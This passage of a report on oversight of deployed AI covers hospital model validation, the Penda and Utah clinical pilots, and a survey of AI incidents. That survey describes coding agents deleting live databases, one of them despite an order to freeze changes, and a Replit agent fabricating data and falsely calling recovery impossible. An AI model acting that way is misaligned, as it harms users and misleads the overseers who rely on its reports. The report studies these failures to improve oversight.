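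Auditors may report fewer violations on repeat visits partly because factories fix some of the problems after the first audit. Suppose an auditor finds ten violations at a factory and reports six a year later. If new auditors typically find eight on a second visit to similar factories, then repairs explain two of the four fewer violations, and familiarity may explain the other two. Even with this comparison, auditors who return may differ from those who don't, perhaps because factories ask for the lenient ones. The result on payment has a similar problem, since suppliers who pay for their own audits may run better factories. But it is more convincing because the Gujarat trial, which assigned auditors at random, also found more honest reports when the factory didn't choose or pay the auditor.

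Bank supervision allows a cleaner comparison. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered US banks on a fixed schedule, so a bank can't choose the more lenient examiner. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) used this schedule to compare the two and found that federal examiners gave the same banks worse ratings than state examiners.

This shows that the examiner's employer matters, but it doesn't prove the banks had captured the state examiners. State agencies may care more about the local economy, since a bad rating can reduce lending to local businesses. They may also have less money and fewer skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues found more support for these explanations than for the idea that examiners are lenient because they hope banks will hire them. The study compares two kinds of visiting examiner, so it doesn't test the effect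 of daily contact. For the hospital, the closest parallel is an AI specialist whose employer also wants short waiting times, and who may, with no thought of personal gain, grade the referral agent more leniently than an outsider would.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York went further and kept examiners permanently at the largest banks it supervised. In 2009, after the financial crisis, it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. Beim interviewed its staff and described examiners who had become too deferential to the banks, but he also described people inside the New York Fed who were afraid to speak up and sought consensus before acting. Outsiders can't tell whether an examiner keeps quiet to please the bank or because the boss dislikes bad news, and moving examiners out of the banks would help only with the first problem. Beim had no comparison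 group, and people explaining a disaster afterwards may blame whichever cause seems most obvious.

The NRC also stations its own inspectors at nuclear plants. These resident inspectors have an office at the plant but work for the NRC, which decides their pay and careers and limits how long they can stay at one site. The limit is meant to keep inspectors from befriending plant staff and adopting their outlook, but having a limit doesn't show that it works. Comparing long-serving inspectors with new ones wouldn't show this either. A long-serving inspector may report fewer problems because they have grown lenient, or because the plant has already fixed the problems they reported earlier.

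### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration doesn't have enough specialists to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees knew the aircraft far better than an outsider could, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. After Airbus announced a more efficient competitor, Boeing modified its existing 737 because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS was originally a minor system for rare situations, but Boeing later gave it more power and let it rely on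 a single sensor. At each step, someone assessed the change as acceptable. Faulty sensor data then led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed.

Boeing employees acting for the FAA had done much of the safety analysis and certification. In an internal Boeing survey that congressional investigators later released, a large minority of respondents said they had felt undue pressure in this role, and many worried about the consequences of reporting it. Employees under pressure may have been more likely to respond, and feeling pressure doesn't mean giving in to it. But because employees feared reporting pressure, the FAA probably heard about only some cases.

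Who paid the certifiers doesn't fully explain the crashes. Barkett and colleagues note that FAA managers overruled their own engineers' concerns, so independent employment didn't guarantee that anyone would listen. Decades of mostly successful cooperation had led the FAA to rely on trust instead of checking. Barkett and colleagues chose the crashes as a case study, along with Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, because investigators had documented these disasters thoroughly. They say the cases show how such failures develop but not how often they happen.

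People can come to accept a departure from safe practice because nothing bad has happened yet, a process called the "normalization of deviance". Before the *Challenger* launch, engineers had seen damage to the seals on the booster rockets several times, and each safe flight made the damage seem more acceptable. This can happen without bribes or friendships with outsiders. A hospital's safety specialist could go through the same process with an AI agent that misgrades referrals. If the agent downgrades a few patients each week and none comes to harm for a year, the specialist may start to treat those errors as normal.

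Barkett and colleagues recommend that safety staff report to managers who aren't responsible for launch dates, and that anyone who overrides a safety objection answer it in writing. Even if the specialist loses the argument, a written answer would let the hospital check whether the reason for accepting the risk still holds after the first patient is harmed.

### Where on-site staff worked and where they failed

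Researchers studied several of these programs because something had gone badly wrong, so failures are probably better documented than successes. Even so, some patterns appear in industries that have little else in common.

On-site staff have the best results where they look for specific kinds of harm that other people can also count. Infection nurses had definitions of a wound infection, pharmacists had lists of dangerous prescriptions, and researchers could check the results in patients' records. The nurses and pharmacists also reported their findings to the people who could change the work. Surgeons learned their own patients' infection rates, and doctors on the intensive-care rounds heard about a bad drug order before the patient got the drug. At the hospital with the referral agent, the cardiology clinic should therefore see its own rate of wrong urgency grades, because a yearly average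 for the whole hospital would be of little use to it.

The time specialists had for the role also mattered. SENIC's ratio called for full-time practitioners, while the reactor advisers often had another job to do when the plant needed their advice. Anyone creating an AI safety post should decide beforehand what the specialist will stop doing during an incident and who will make the phone calls.

Programs failed where an organization could satisfy a requirement just by filling a post. Hospitals could have an infection-control program without enough nurses, and reactors could have an adviser asleep in another part of the plant. Safety officers can produce documents for an inspector without changing how anyone works. They also tend to hear about new equipment after the purchase, when the remaining options are mostly training and warning signs. An AI specialist who first sees the referral agent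 after the hospital has signed the contract will have less influence over what the agent logs and which permissions it has.

Some safety staff, such as the FAA's engineers, raised the right concern but were overruled, and better detection would not have helped them. The authority to stop work would help only if specialists could use it without losing the cooperation of the people whose work they stop, a dilemma the Danish coordinators faced.

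The evidence is mixed on how closely safety specialists should work with the teams they advise. Staff at several reactors seemed to lack confidence in their dedicated advisers, while dual-role advisers, who had helped run the shift, sometimes missed its mistakes. Rotation only partly solves this, because a new specialist joins the team and gradually adopts its view of the system. The example of the chance visitors at the reactors suggests an easier addition. Two hospitals that use the same agent could swap specialists for a day each month, and each specialist would review only the other's unexplained cases and recent diagnoses. The visitor would know how the agent tends to fail but would have had no part in the decisions under review. Patient privacy rules would complicate the swap, and a day may be too short to understand another hospital's routines, although the engineering supervisor at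 Oyster Creek noticed the problem on walking into the room.

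## How hospitals check the clinical AI they use

Hospitals have the longest record of employing technical staff to work between software vendors and users. These clinical informaticians spend most of their time on the electronic health record, the system that holds patients' notes, orders and test results. They decide with ward staff which alerts should interrupt a doctor, and each change to an alert affects every patient it covers. They also test the vendor's updates before clinicians get them, train staff and trace the causes of complaints. Predictive models often arrive as a feature of the record system, so informaticians tend to check them too.

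At many large US hospitals, the senior informatician is a doctor called the chief medical information officer, who reports to the chief information officer, the chief medical officer or both. A chief information officer may have chosen the record system and have to defend its cost. A chief medical officer deals more directly with the harm a bad model could do but usually has less control over its settings. According to ASTP (2025), the US government's health technology office, three-quarters of hospitals said that more than one entity was accountable for evaluating their predictive AI. Several reviewers may catch more faults than one would, but each may assume that another has already checked.

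### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large vendor of health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was proprietary, so a hospital had to test it on its own patients to find out how well it worked.

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a model that predicts sepsis and published the results in 2021. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* gives their main figures. The model's AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, was 0.63. This is the chance that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't, so random guessing would get 0.5. The model flagged 33% of the patients who developed sepsis,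 and 12% of its flags were right. For every 100 patients with sepsis, it would therefore miss 67 and flag about 240 patients who didn't have it.

Epic's own tests had given better results, which may be partly due to how Epic built and tested the model. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a warning that follows the order comes too late to be much use. Epic also compared the model's scores with a nonclinical record of who had sepsis, which may not match what doctors would have found at the bedside.

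Michigan's result did not show how well the model performed elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs of 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, which range from slightly worse than chance to good. Researchers defined sepsis and timed the predictions differently, which probably explains some of the spread. Even so, a hospital could not safely assume that another hospital's result, good or bad, applied to its own patients.

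### Covid and the surge of alerts

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first Covid patient arrived. Nurses had reported that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, then counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems to check the nurses' reports.

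Researchers compared a week of sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals from three weeks before each health system's first Covid case with a week from three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, because hospitals had canceled planned surgery, but the number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and some of these alerts may have been correct, since the remaining patients were sicker. But even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, because many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections.

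On average across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with alerts began to climb in the second week after the first case. If Michigan followed the average, it took about two to three weeks to detect the problem. The nurses noticed it without statistics, and the hospital could switch the alerts off without waiting for Epic to change the model.

The model's low accuracy took much longer to discover. Michigan published its validation three years after Epic released the model, although the university's staff presumably knew the results earlier. Nurses will complain if they get twice as many alerts, but they get no alert when the model misses a patient with sepsis. To find the missed cases, a hospital needs an informatician or a researcher to go back through the records of patients who had sepsis and look up their scores.

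### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which uses a different statistical method and which Epic can tune to each hospital's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model first. The health systems also ran the old version silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients.

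The new version was better than the old one at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, and roughly matched the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic reported from its own tests. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they counted.

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis patients left out of the test |
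| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The third column strongly supports local testing. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many of the patients it caught at 14. A high AUC also doesn't guarantee useful alerts. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

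The last column shows patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour, before a basic blood test had come back. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores in that situation, so the researchers excluded these patients. At Michigan, the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all the sepsis patients. Many of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill on arrival that doctors didn't need the model. But a hospital manager who reads only that the model catches 60% of cases would overestimate the share of all sepsis patients it catches.

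False alarms are still common. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. At five minutes each, that's about two to three hours of work, which seems worthwhile for a condition that kills so many people. But a nurse who has seen 20 false alarms in a row may not spend five minutes on the next one. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours after the first, which reduces interruptions but does not make any alert more likely to be right. Wong and colleagues suggest having a nurse or a team screen the flagged patients.

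The results may make the model look somewhat better than it is. The study's definition of sepsis depends partly on whether doctors ordered antibiotics and cultures. An alert can prompt those orders, which would make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, so this effect was probably small. The study also doesn't show whether fewer patients died, or how the model performs at a hospital that hasn't tuned it.

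Hospitals still depend on Epic for much of what they know about the product. Epic gave the researchers its accuracy figures for the new version in an online meeting in February 2025. According to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version as of August 2025, and more than 100 organizations were still using the old one.

### How many hospitals test their models

The four health systems in the 2026 study all had researchers who could run the study. Using survey data, Nong and colleagues (2025, *Health Affairs*) found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested for bias, for example by checking whether a model works less well for one racial group. About two in five hospitals with predictive models were therefore relying on someone else's evidence that the models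 were accurate.

Hospitals were more likely to test if they built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. MedTech Dive reports that 79% of the hospitals with models got some from the vendor of their record system, 59% used other outside suppliers, and just over half had built some themselves. Building a model takes data scientists, who can also test one, so hospitals that buy models may test less because they lack staff rather than because they are careless. Paige Nong, the lead author, told the University of Minnesota that hospitals with fewer resources buy products off the shelf that may not suit their patients. Models may therefore be most likely to fit badly at the hospitals least able to check them.

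These percentages probably overstate how much testing hospitals do. Hospitals reported on themselves, and a "test" could be anything from a formal study to a quick look at a spreadsheet. More recent federal data also suggest that testing is incomplete. The share of hospitals using predictive AI rose to 71% in 2024, and ASTP found that most of these hospitals had tested and monitored some of their models, but fewer had done so for all or most of them. The fastest-growing uses were billing and scheduling, where doctors are less likely to notice a mistake than they are with a sepsis alert. The referral agent in the earlier examples would be in this group.

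Hospitals can't count on manufacturers to monitor their tools either. Williams and Scurrell cite a 2026 finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after release.

### Help for small hospitals

A small hospital that hired an informatician would still have too few patients to check a model's accuracy quickly. Suppose a rural hospital admits 1,000 people a year and 40 of them develop sepsis. If the model catches 24 of the 40, its measured sensitivity is 60%, but the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. The hospital would need several years of data to tell a good model from a mediocre one, and by then the vendor would probably have replaced the model. Testing for bias is even harder, because it means dividing the 40 patients into smaller groups.

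Ten such hospitals together would have 400 cases a year, and the margin of error would shrink to about 5 points. They could pool their results as the 2026 sepsis study did, in which each health system ran the same analysis on its own data and the researchers combined the results without moving patient records between sites. One expert team could write the analysis for dozens of small hospitals, and each hospital would need only someone able to run it. Pooling would hide differences between the hospitals, so a hospital with unusual patients would still have to look at its own cases.

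Nong and colleagues call for programs that provide hospitals with technical support, testing tools and training. Written guidance has been the most widespread form of help so far. In June 2025, the Joint Commission, which sets standards for US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians, announced a partnership. It aims to spread good practice to more than 80% of US healthcare organizations (Joint Commission, 2025). Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, said the guidance should be usable by hospitals at any resource level, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Joint Commission, CHAI Publish Guidance on AI Development*. But written guidance doesn't provide the staff a hospital needs to validate its models.

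### Guidance and certification

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) released their first joint guidance in September 2025. They ask hospitals to have policies for testing AI locally, monitoring it and reporting safety events, but the guidance is not binding, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues point out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists the five areas the certification covers: governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring of safety and performance, and transparency and training. At about the same time, CHAI published playbooks that more than 100 healthcare organizations had helped write. The playbooks include sections on staff and other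 resources, risk assessments, and managing outside vendors.

The certificate covers the hospital's procedures and is not an endorsement of any AI product or use, as the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) notes. This is reasonable, given how differently the sepsis model performed at four well-run health systems. But a certified hospital could still be running a poor model if its committee meets on schedule and nobody checks which cases the model missed, much as accredited hospitals could have weak infection-control programs. A voluntary certificate is also likely to attract hospitals that already test their models. An assessor could guard against both problems by asking to see the last model the hospital changed or switched off, and the data behind that decision.

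### Active support in Kenyan clinics

The sepsis model produces a number, while newer clinical tools use large language models, which read a doctor's notes and comment on them in words. One of the largest studies of such a tool in routine care took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship.

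Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background while the clinician types. It shows a green check mark if it finds no problem and a yellow bell for a moderate concern. A serious concern produces a red pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before deciding what to do. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) analyzed 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given the tool to about half of its clinicians. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit came from, or that the study was about AI, graded the notes from 5,666 visits.

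For the first month, Penda trained the clinicians and then mostly left them to use the tool on their own. Clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as in the other group, where the software logged the alerts without showing them. From March 1, Penda gave clinicians with the tool more active support. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, managers discussed cases in which a red alert had helped, and each clinician learned how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

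| Type of error | Reduction with the tool, first month | Reduction with active support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6%, not statistically significant | 16% |
| Treatment | 4%, not statistically significant | 13% |

The coaching may not account for the whole improvement, because Penda also fixed a technical fault during the first month. Staff who sat with clinicians at every clinic found that the tool had become so slow that its advice often arrived too late. Engineers rewrote the code, and the average response time fell to under three seconds. Clinicians had also had a month to get used to the tool. The difference between the two periods may also be partly chance. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that it falls just short of statistical significance for treatment errors, and further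 short for diagnostic errors.

The discovery of the slow responses is good evidence for having staff on site, however much the coaching contributed. Pre-launch tests had missed the problem because it appeared only when many clinicians used the tool at once. Staff also learned that some clinicians wrote their notes after sending the patient to the pharmacy, so a warning about the prescription came after the patient had the drugs. A developer reading the alerts would have seen sensible advice and no sign of either problem.

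OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyze it and chose the physicians who graded the visits. Those physicians agreed on whether a visit contained an error only somewhat more often than chance would predict. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

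### A later trial of the same tool

A second trial at Penda began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients, as reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. This time the main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

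Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated 23% lower odds of failure with the tool, but the interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. One of the researchers told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because so few treatments fail. The tool improved the notes, and the experts were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when clinicians used it.

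The trial didn't vary how much support clinicians got, so it can't show that active support works. The researchers added no incentives to use the tool. In the 1,000 red alerts they reviewed, clinicians fully followed the advice in about 20% of cases, partly followed it in 57% and ignored it in 23%. In 72% of these cases, experts thought clinicians had made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice, so more coaching might have helped.

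But pushing clinicians to clear their red alerts carries a risk, because the experts in the same review rated about 4% of the alerts as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. A clinician ranked on unresolved alerts has a reason to follow those too, just as an engineer paid for adoption has a reason to neglect faults. Penda could reduce this risk by also crediting clinicians who reject a bad alert and report it.

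Both Penda studies mainly show that on-site staff can get clinicians to use the tool's good advice. They provide less evidence about how quickly such staff would catch bad advice, although Penda reviewed every case in which a patient came to harm and found none that the tool had directly caused.

### Utah's gradual removal of the doctor

At Penda a clinician makes every decision, but in October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. Physicians review less as the pilot goes on. Patients upload photographs of their face and answer questions about their health, and the AI chooses a topical treatment. Patients who need another kind of drug or aren't improving go to one of the company's clinicians.

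Physician review has three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician checks each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next group, a physician checks each one after the AI has issued it. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* puts this group at about 500 patients, while Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, has the stage end at the 500th patient overall.
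- After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

Only the first stage can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it. A hundred patients are also too few to reveal rare mistakes. If the AI makes a serious error for one patient in 200, there is a 61% chance that it will make none for the first 100. Nolla says it tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which should have caught the more common mistakes.

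Under the detection-lag model, the time it takes to find an error in the last stage depends heavily on the sample size. Suppose the AI treats 50 new patients a week with the same error rate, and the physician recognizes every error. Checking all 50 would find an error every four weeks on average, but checking only five a week would find one every 40 weeks, which is most of the pilot. Weekly check-ins with patients might reveal some problems sooner. A major update to the AI should restart the count, because the earlier version treated the first 100 patients.

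The state has kept some control. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm the AI causes, and it can share data with outside auditors the state has vetted. Nolla also sends the state monthly reports on how many patients it has served and what happened to them.

Utah had already tried this with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The thresholds were higher there. Physicians were to check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. But they were Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside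 Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has since started an independent review. Doctors often disagree with each other, so the 9% of renewals the physicians disagreed with weren't necessarily dangerous.

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) replied that it looked forward to involving the board more in vetting and oversight. A state official told KSL that board members had helped to develop the Nolla pilot.

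### Tools the hospital has already bought

Doctronic's physicians were judging their employer's product. A hospital's informaticians are in a similar but milder position when they test a model that the hospital has paid for, trained its staff to use and perhaps announced to the press.

No study seems to have measured how often this leads hospitals to keep a bad model. At least 100 organizations were still using Epic's first sepsis model in 2025, four years after the Michigan results became public. They aren't clear examples, because some may have tested the model and found that it worked well enough, and others may have lacked the staff to install and tune the new version.

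Michigan is a counterexample, because its staff published poor results for a product that their own hospital was using. But they were also academic researchers, and a paper in a leading journal helps a researcher's career even if it embarrasses the hospital. In Tirole's terms, the university system rewarded them for reporting. An informatician at a small community hospital who finds the same fault gets no such reward and may have to tell the chief information officer that the purchase was a mistake.

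A hospital can make that conversation easier by agreeing on a limit before it buys a model. It might decide to pause a sepsis model if fewer than one in ten flagged patients turns out to have sepsis, or if the model misses more than half of the cases in any quarter. The informatician would then be reporting that the model had crossed a limit the executives had set themselves.

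## Who first noticed known AI incidents

Hospital researchers could show how the sepsis model failed because they had patients' records to compare with its alerts. Outside medicine, most public accounts of AI incidents come from people who lost data and wrote about it, or from developers describing misuse they had stopped. Nine of the better-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026 mostly fit the prediction that deployers notice local failures first and developers notice widely spread misuse first. Users or deployers first noticed all three coding-agent failures, and developers seem to have first noticed five of the six cases of misuse. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because whoever noticed an incident usually also decided whether to publish it.

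### Coding agents that deleted live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing Replit's coding agent, which writes software and can run commands on the systems where that software operates. On the ninth day, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database despite his order to freeze all changes, according to Tom's Hardware. He had already complained earlier in the trial about unrequested changes, overwritten code and invented data. SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin claimed the agent then produced fake reports and user data, along with messages that described recovery as impossible. He seems to have believed those messages, although The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes.

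Alexey Grigorev, whose DataTalks.Club platform hosts online courses, published an hour-by-hour account of a similar loss, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, under the name alexeyondata. It describes how Grigorev used Anthropic's Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud on the night of February 26, 2026. Both sites shared one setup in Terraform, a program that builds and deletes cloud systems using a file that lists what already exists. Grigorev had rejected the agent's recommendation to keep the sites separate, because sharing saved $5 to $10 a month.

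The work began at about 10 PM, and Grigorev soon noticed that Terraform was creating many systems that should already have existed. Terraform's state file, which records what it manages, was still on an old computer, so Terraform had treated the cloud account as empty. Grigorev stopped the run, told the agent to delete only the duplicates and copied the old file across. The agent loaded that file and then proposed deleting everything recorded in it, as a cleaner way to finish the job. Grigorev didn't stop it. The file included the course platform, so the command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and every backup Grigorev could see. Grigorev then checked the course website, found it down, and was looking for backups by around 11 PM. AWS found a copy that customers can't see and restored the database 24 hours after the deletion.

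The third deletion happened on April 24, 2026, according to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. PocketOS, a startup whose software runs car rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS founder Jer Crane wrote that the agent deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds. Crane notified Railway, which hosted the database, within ten minutes. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage.

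Railway was in a poor position to notice the deletion by itself. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's machine. The token was valid for everything in the account, and Railway's system handled the request like one from any ordinary script. Anthropic and the maker of Cursor probably couldn't have recognized the problem either, because a command to delete a storage volume looks the same whether the volume holds test data or a company's bookings. Railway later recovered all the data and now makes such deletions reversible for 48 hours.

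News sites have reported similar losses elsewhere. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covered a developer's case. Two Tom's Hardware articles covered the loss of a finished television season (*Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*) and a year of lecture notes (*Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*).

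### Misuse that developers reported

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to break into computer systems. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), each task looked legitimate by itself, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak the group sent several requests per second, far faster than a person could work. It also gave Claude much more data than Claude wrote back, which suggested that Claude was sorting through stolen files rather than writing explanations for a person.

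Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation while banning accounts and notifying targets. It doesn't say when the operation started, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. It also doesn't say whether any targets had already noticed a break-in.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organizations, partly through hotels' guest wifi. Microsoft reported on the wifi method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, so it may have noticed part of the campaign first, from the victims' side. In another operation, criminals stole a company's key for paid access to an AI model and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Anthropic doesn't say when that company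 found out.

WhatsApp noticed a network of scammers before OpenAI did. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes people in Cambodia who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to victims, some of which they sent over WhatsApp. OpenAI started investigating after a lead from WhatsApp's staff. In the scammers' ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI then found evidence that probably wouldn't have appeared in the messages to victims, such as records of workers' debts and fines. These records suggested that some of the scammers were themselves victims of trafficking.

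On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. The Russian operatives, who targeted Latin America, mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors. An outside expert told NPR that this shortcut helped get them caught (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that some of the operatives' false stories spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. Outsiders had therefore noticed individual falsehoods, but apparently not the operation behind them.

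The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The earliest article OpenAI found dates from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026, so the campaign may have run for 15 months before OpenAI announced it. The detection lag could be much shorter, because the operators may not have used ChatGPT from the start and OpenAI may have noticed them some time before the announcement.

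Developers can see what these operators write but often can't see what happens afterwards. The Russian progress reports credited the operatives with events they hadn't caused. In an earlier case, OpenAI overestimated the reach of a campaign that appeared to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, and independent researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. Some operators also use several companies' models, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), so each developer may see only part of an operation.

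### The nine incidents compared

"Unclear" in the table means that the public accounts described above don't settle the point.

| What went wrong | When it began | Who noticed first | Lag | What revealed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit's agent deleted a live database | July 2025 | User | Probably a day or less | The missing data |
| Claude Code deleted DataTalks.Club's course platform | February 26, 2026, about 11 PM | Deployer (the owner) | Minutes | The website was down |
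| Cursor's agent deleted PocketOS's database | April 24, 2026 | Deployer | Under 10 minutes | The missing database |
| Chinese group used Claude for espionage | Unclear; detected mid-September 2025 | Developer | Unclear | Sustained activity on the accounts |
| Russian group used Claude for espionage | Unclear | Developer, though Microsoft may have seen part of it earlier | Unclear | Unclear |
| Criminals used a company's stolen AI key | Unclear; stopped by August 2026 | Developer, by its own account | About three weeks | Unclear |
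| Cambodian scammers used ChatGPT | Unclear; stopped in 2026 | Outsider (WhatsApp) | Unclear | A lead from WhatsApp, then the accounts' prompts |
| Russian influence campaign in Latin America | Unclear | Developer | Unclear | Progress reports written with ChatGPT |
| Iranian campaign with fake journalists | By July 2025 | Developer | Up to 15 months | Prompts, and articles under the fake names |

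Eight of the nine incidents fit the prediction, and the scam network is the exception. WhatsApp neither trained nor deployed the model, but it carried messages to the victims. Companies whose services attackers use to reach people can therefore also detect misuse, but the division of work between developer and deployer leaves them out.

The misuse cases are a poor test of embedded staff, however. In five of the six, the attackers held the accounts themselves and had no employer who might have hired a safety specialist to watch them. Only the sixth, which involved a stolen key, had a legitimate customer with a reason to look for misuse. The other five therefore can't show that developers notice misuse sooner than embedded staff would. A specialist at one of the targets might have noticed the break-in, but that would have been ordinary computer security work.

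The deletions are a poor test for a different reason. The owner of a missing database is bound to be among the first to notice. The prediction is more interesting for quiet failures, such as the referral agent's downgrades, where the system keeps working and the results look normal. None of the nine incidents began that way, although the invented data in Lemkin's trial comes closest.

The Iranian campaign is a reason not to rely on the detection-lag model's figure of two days for developers. That figure is based on the assumption that a developer would recognize one case in twenty. Polishing an article for an invented journalist looks almost the same as polishing one for a real journalist, so developers may recognize a far smaller share of this kind of misuse.

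### What doesn't get published

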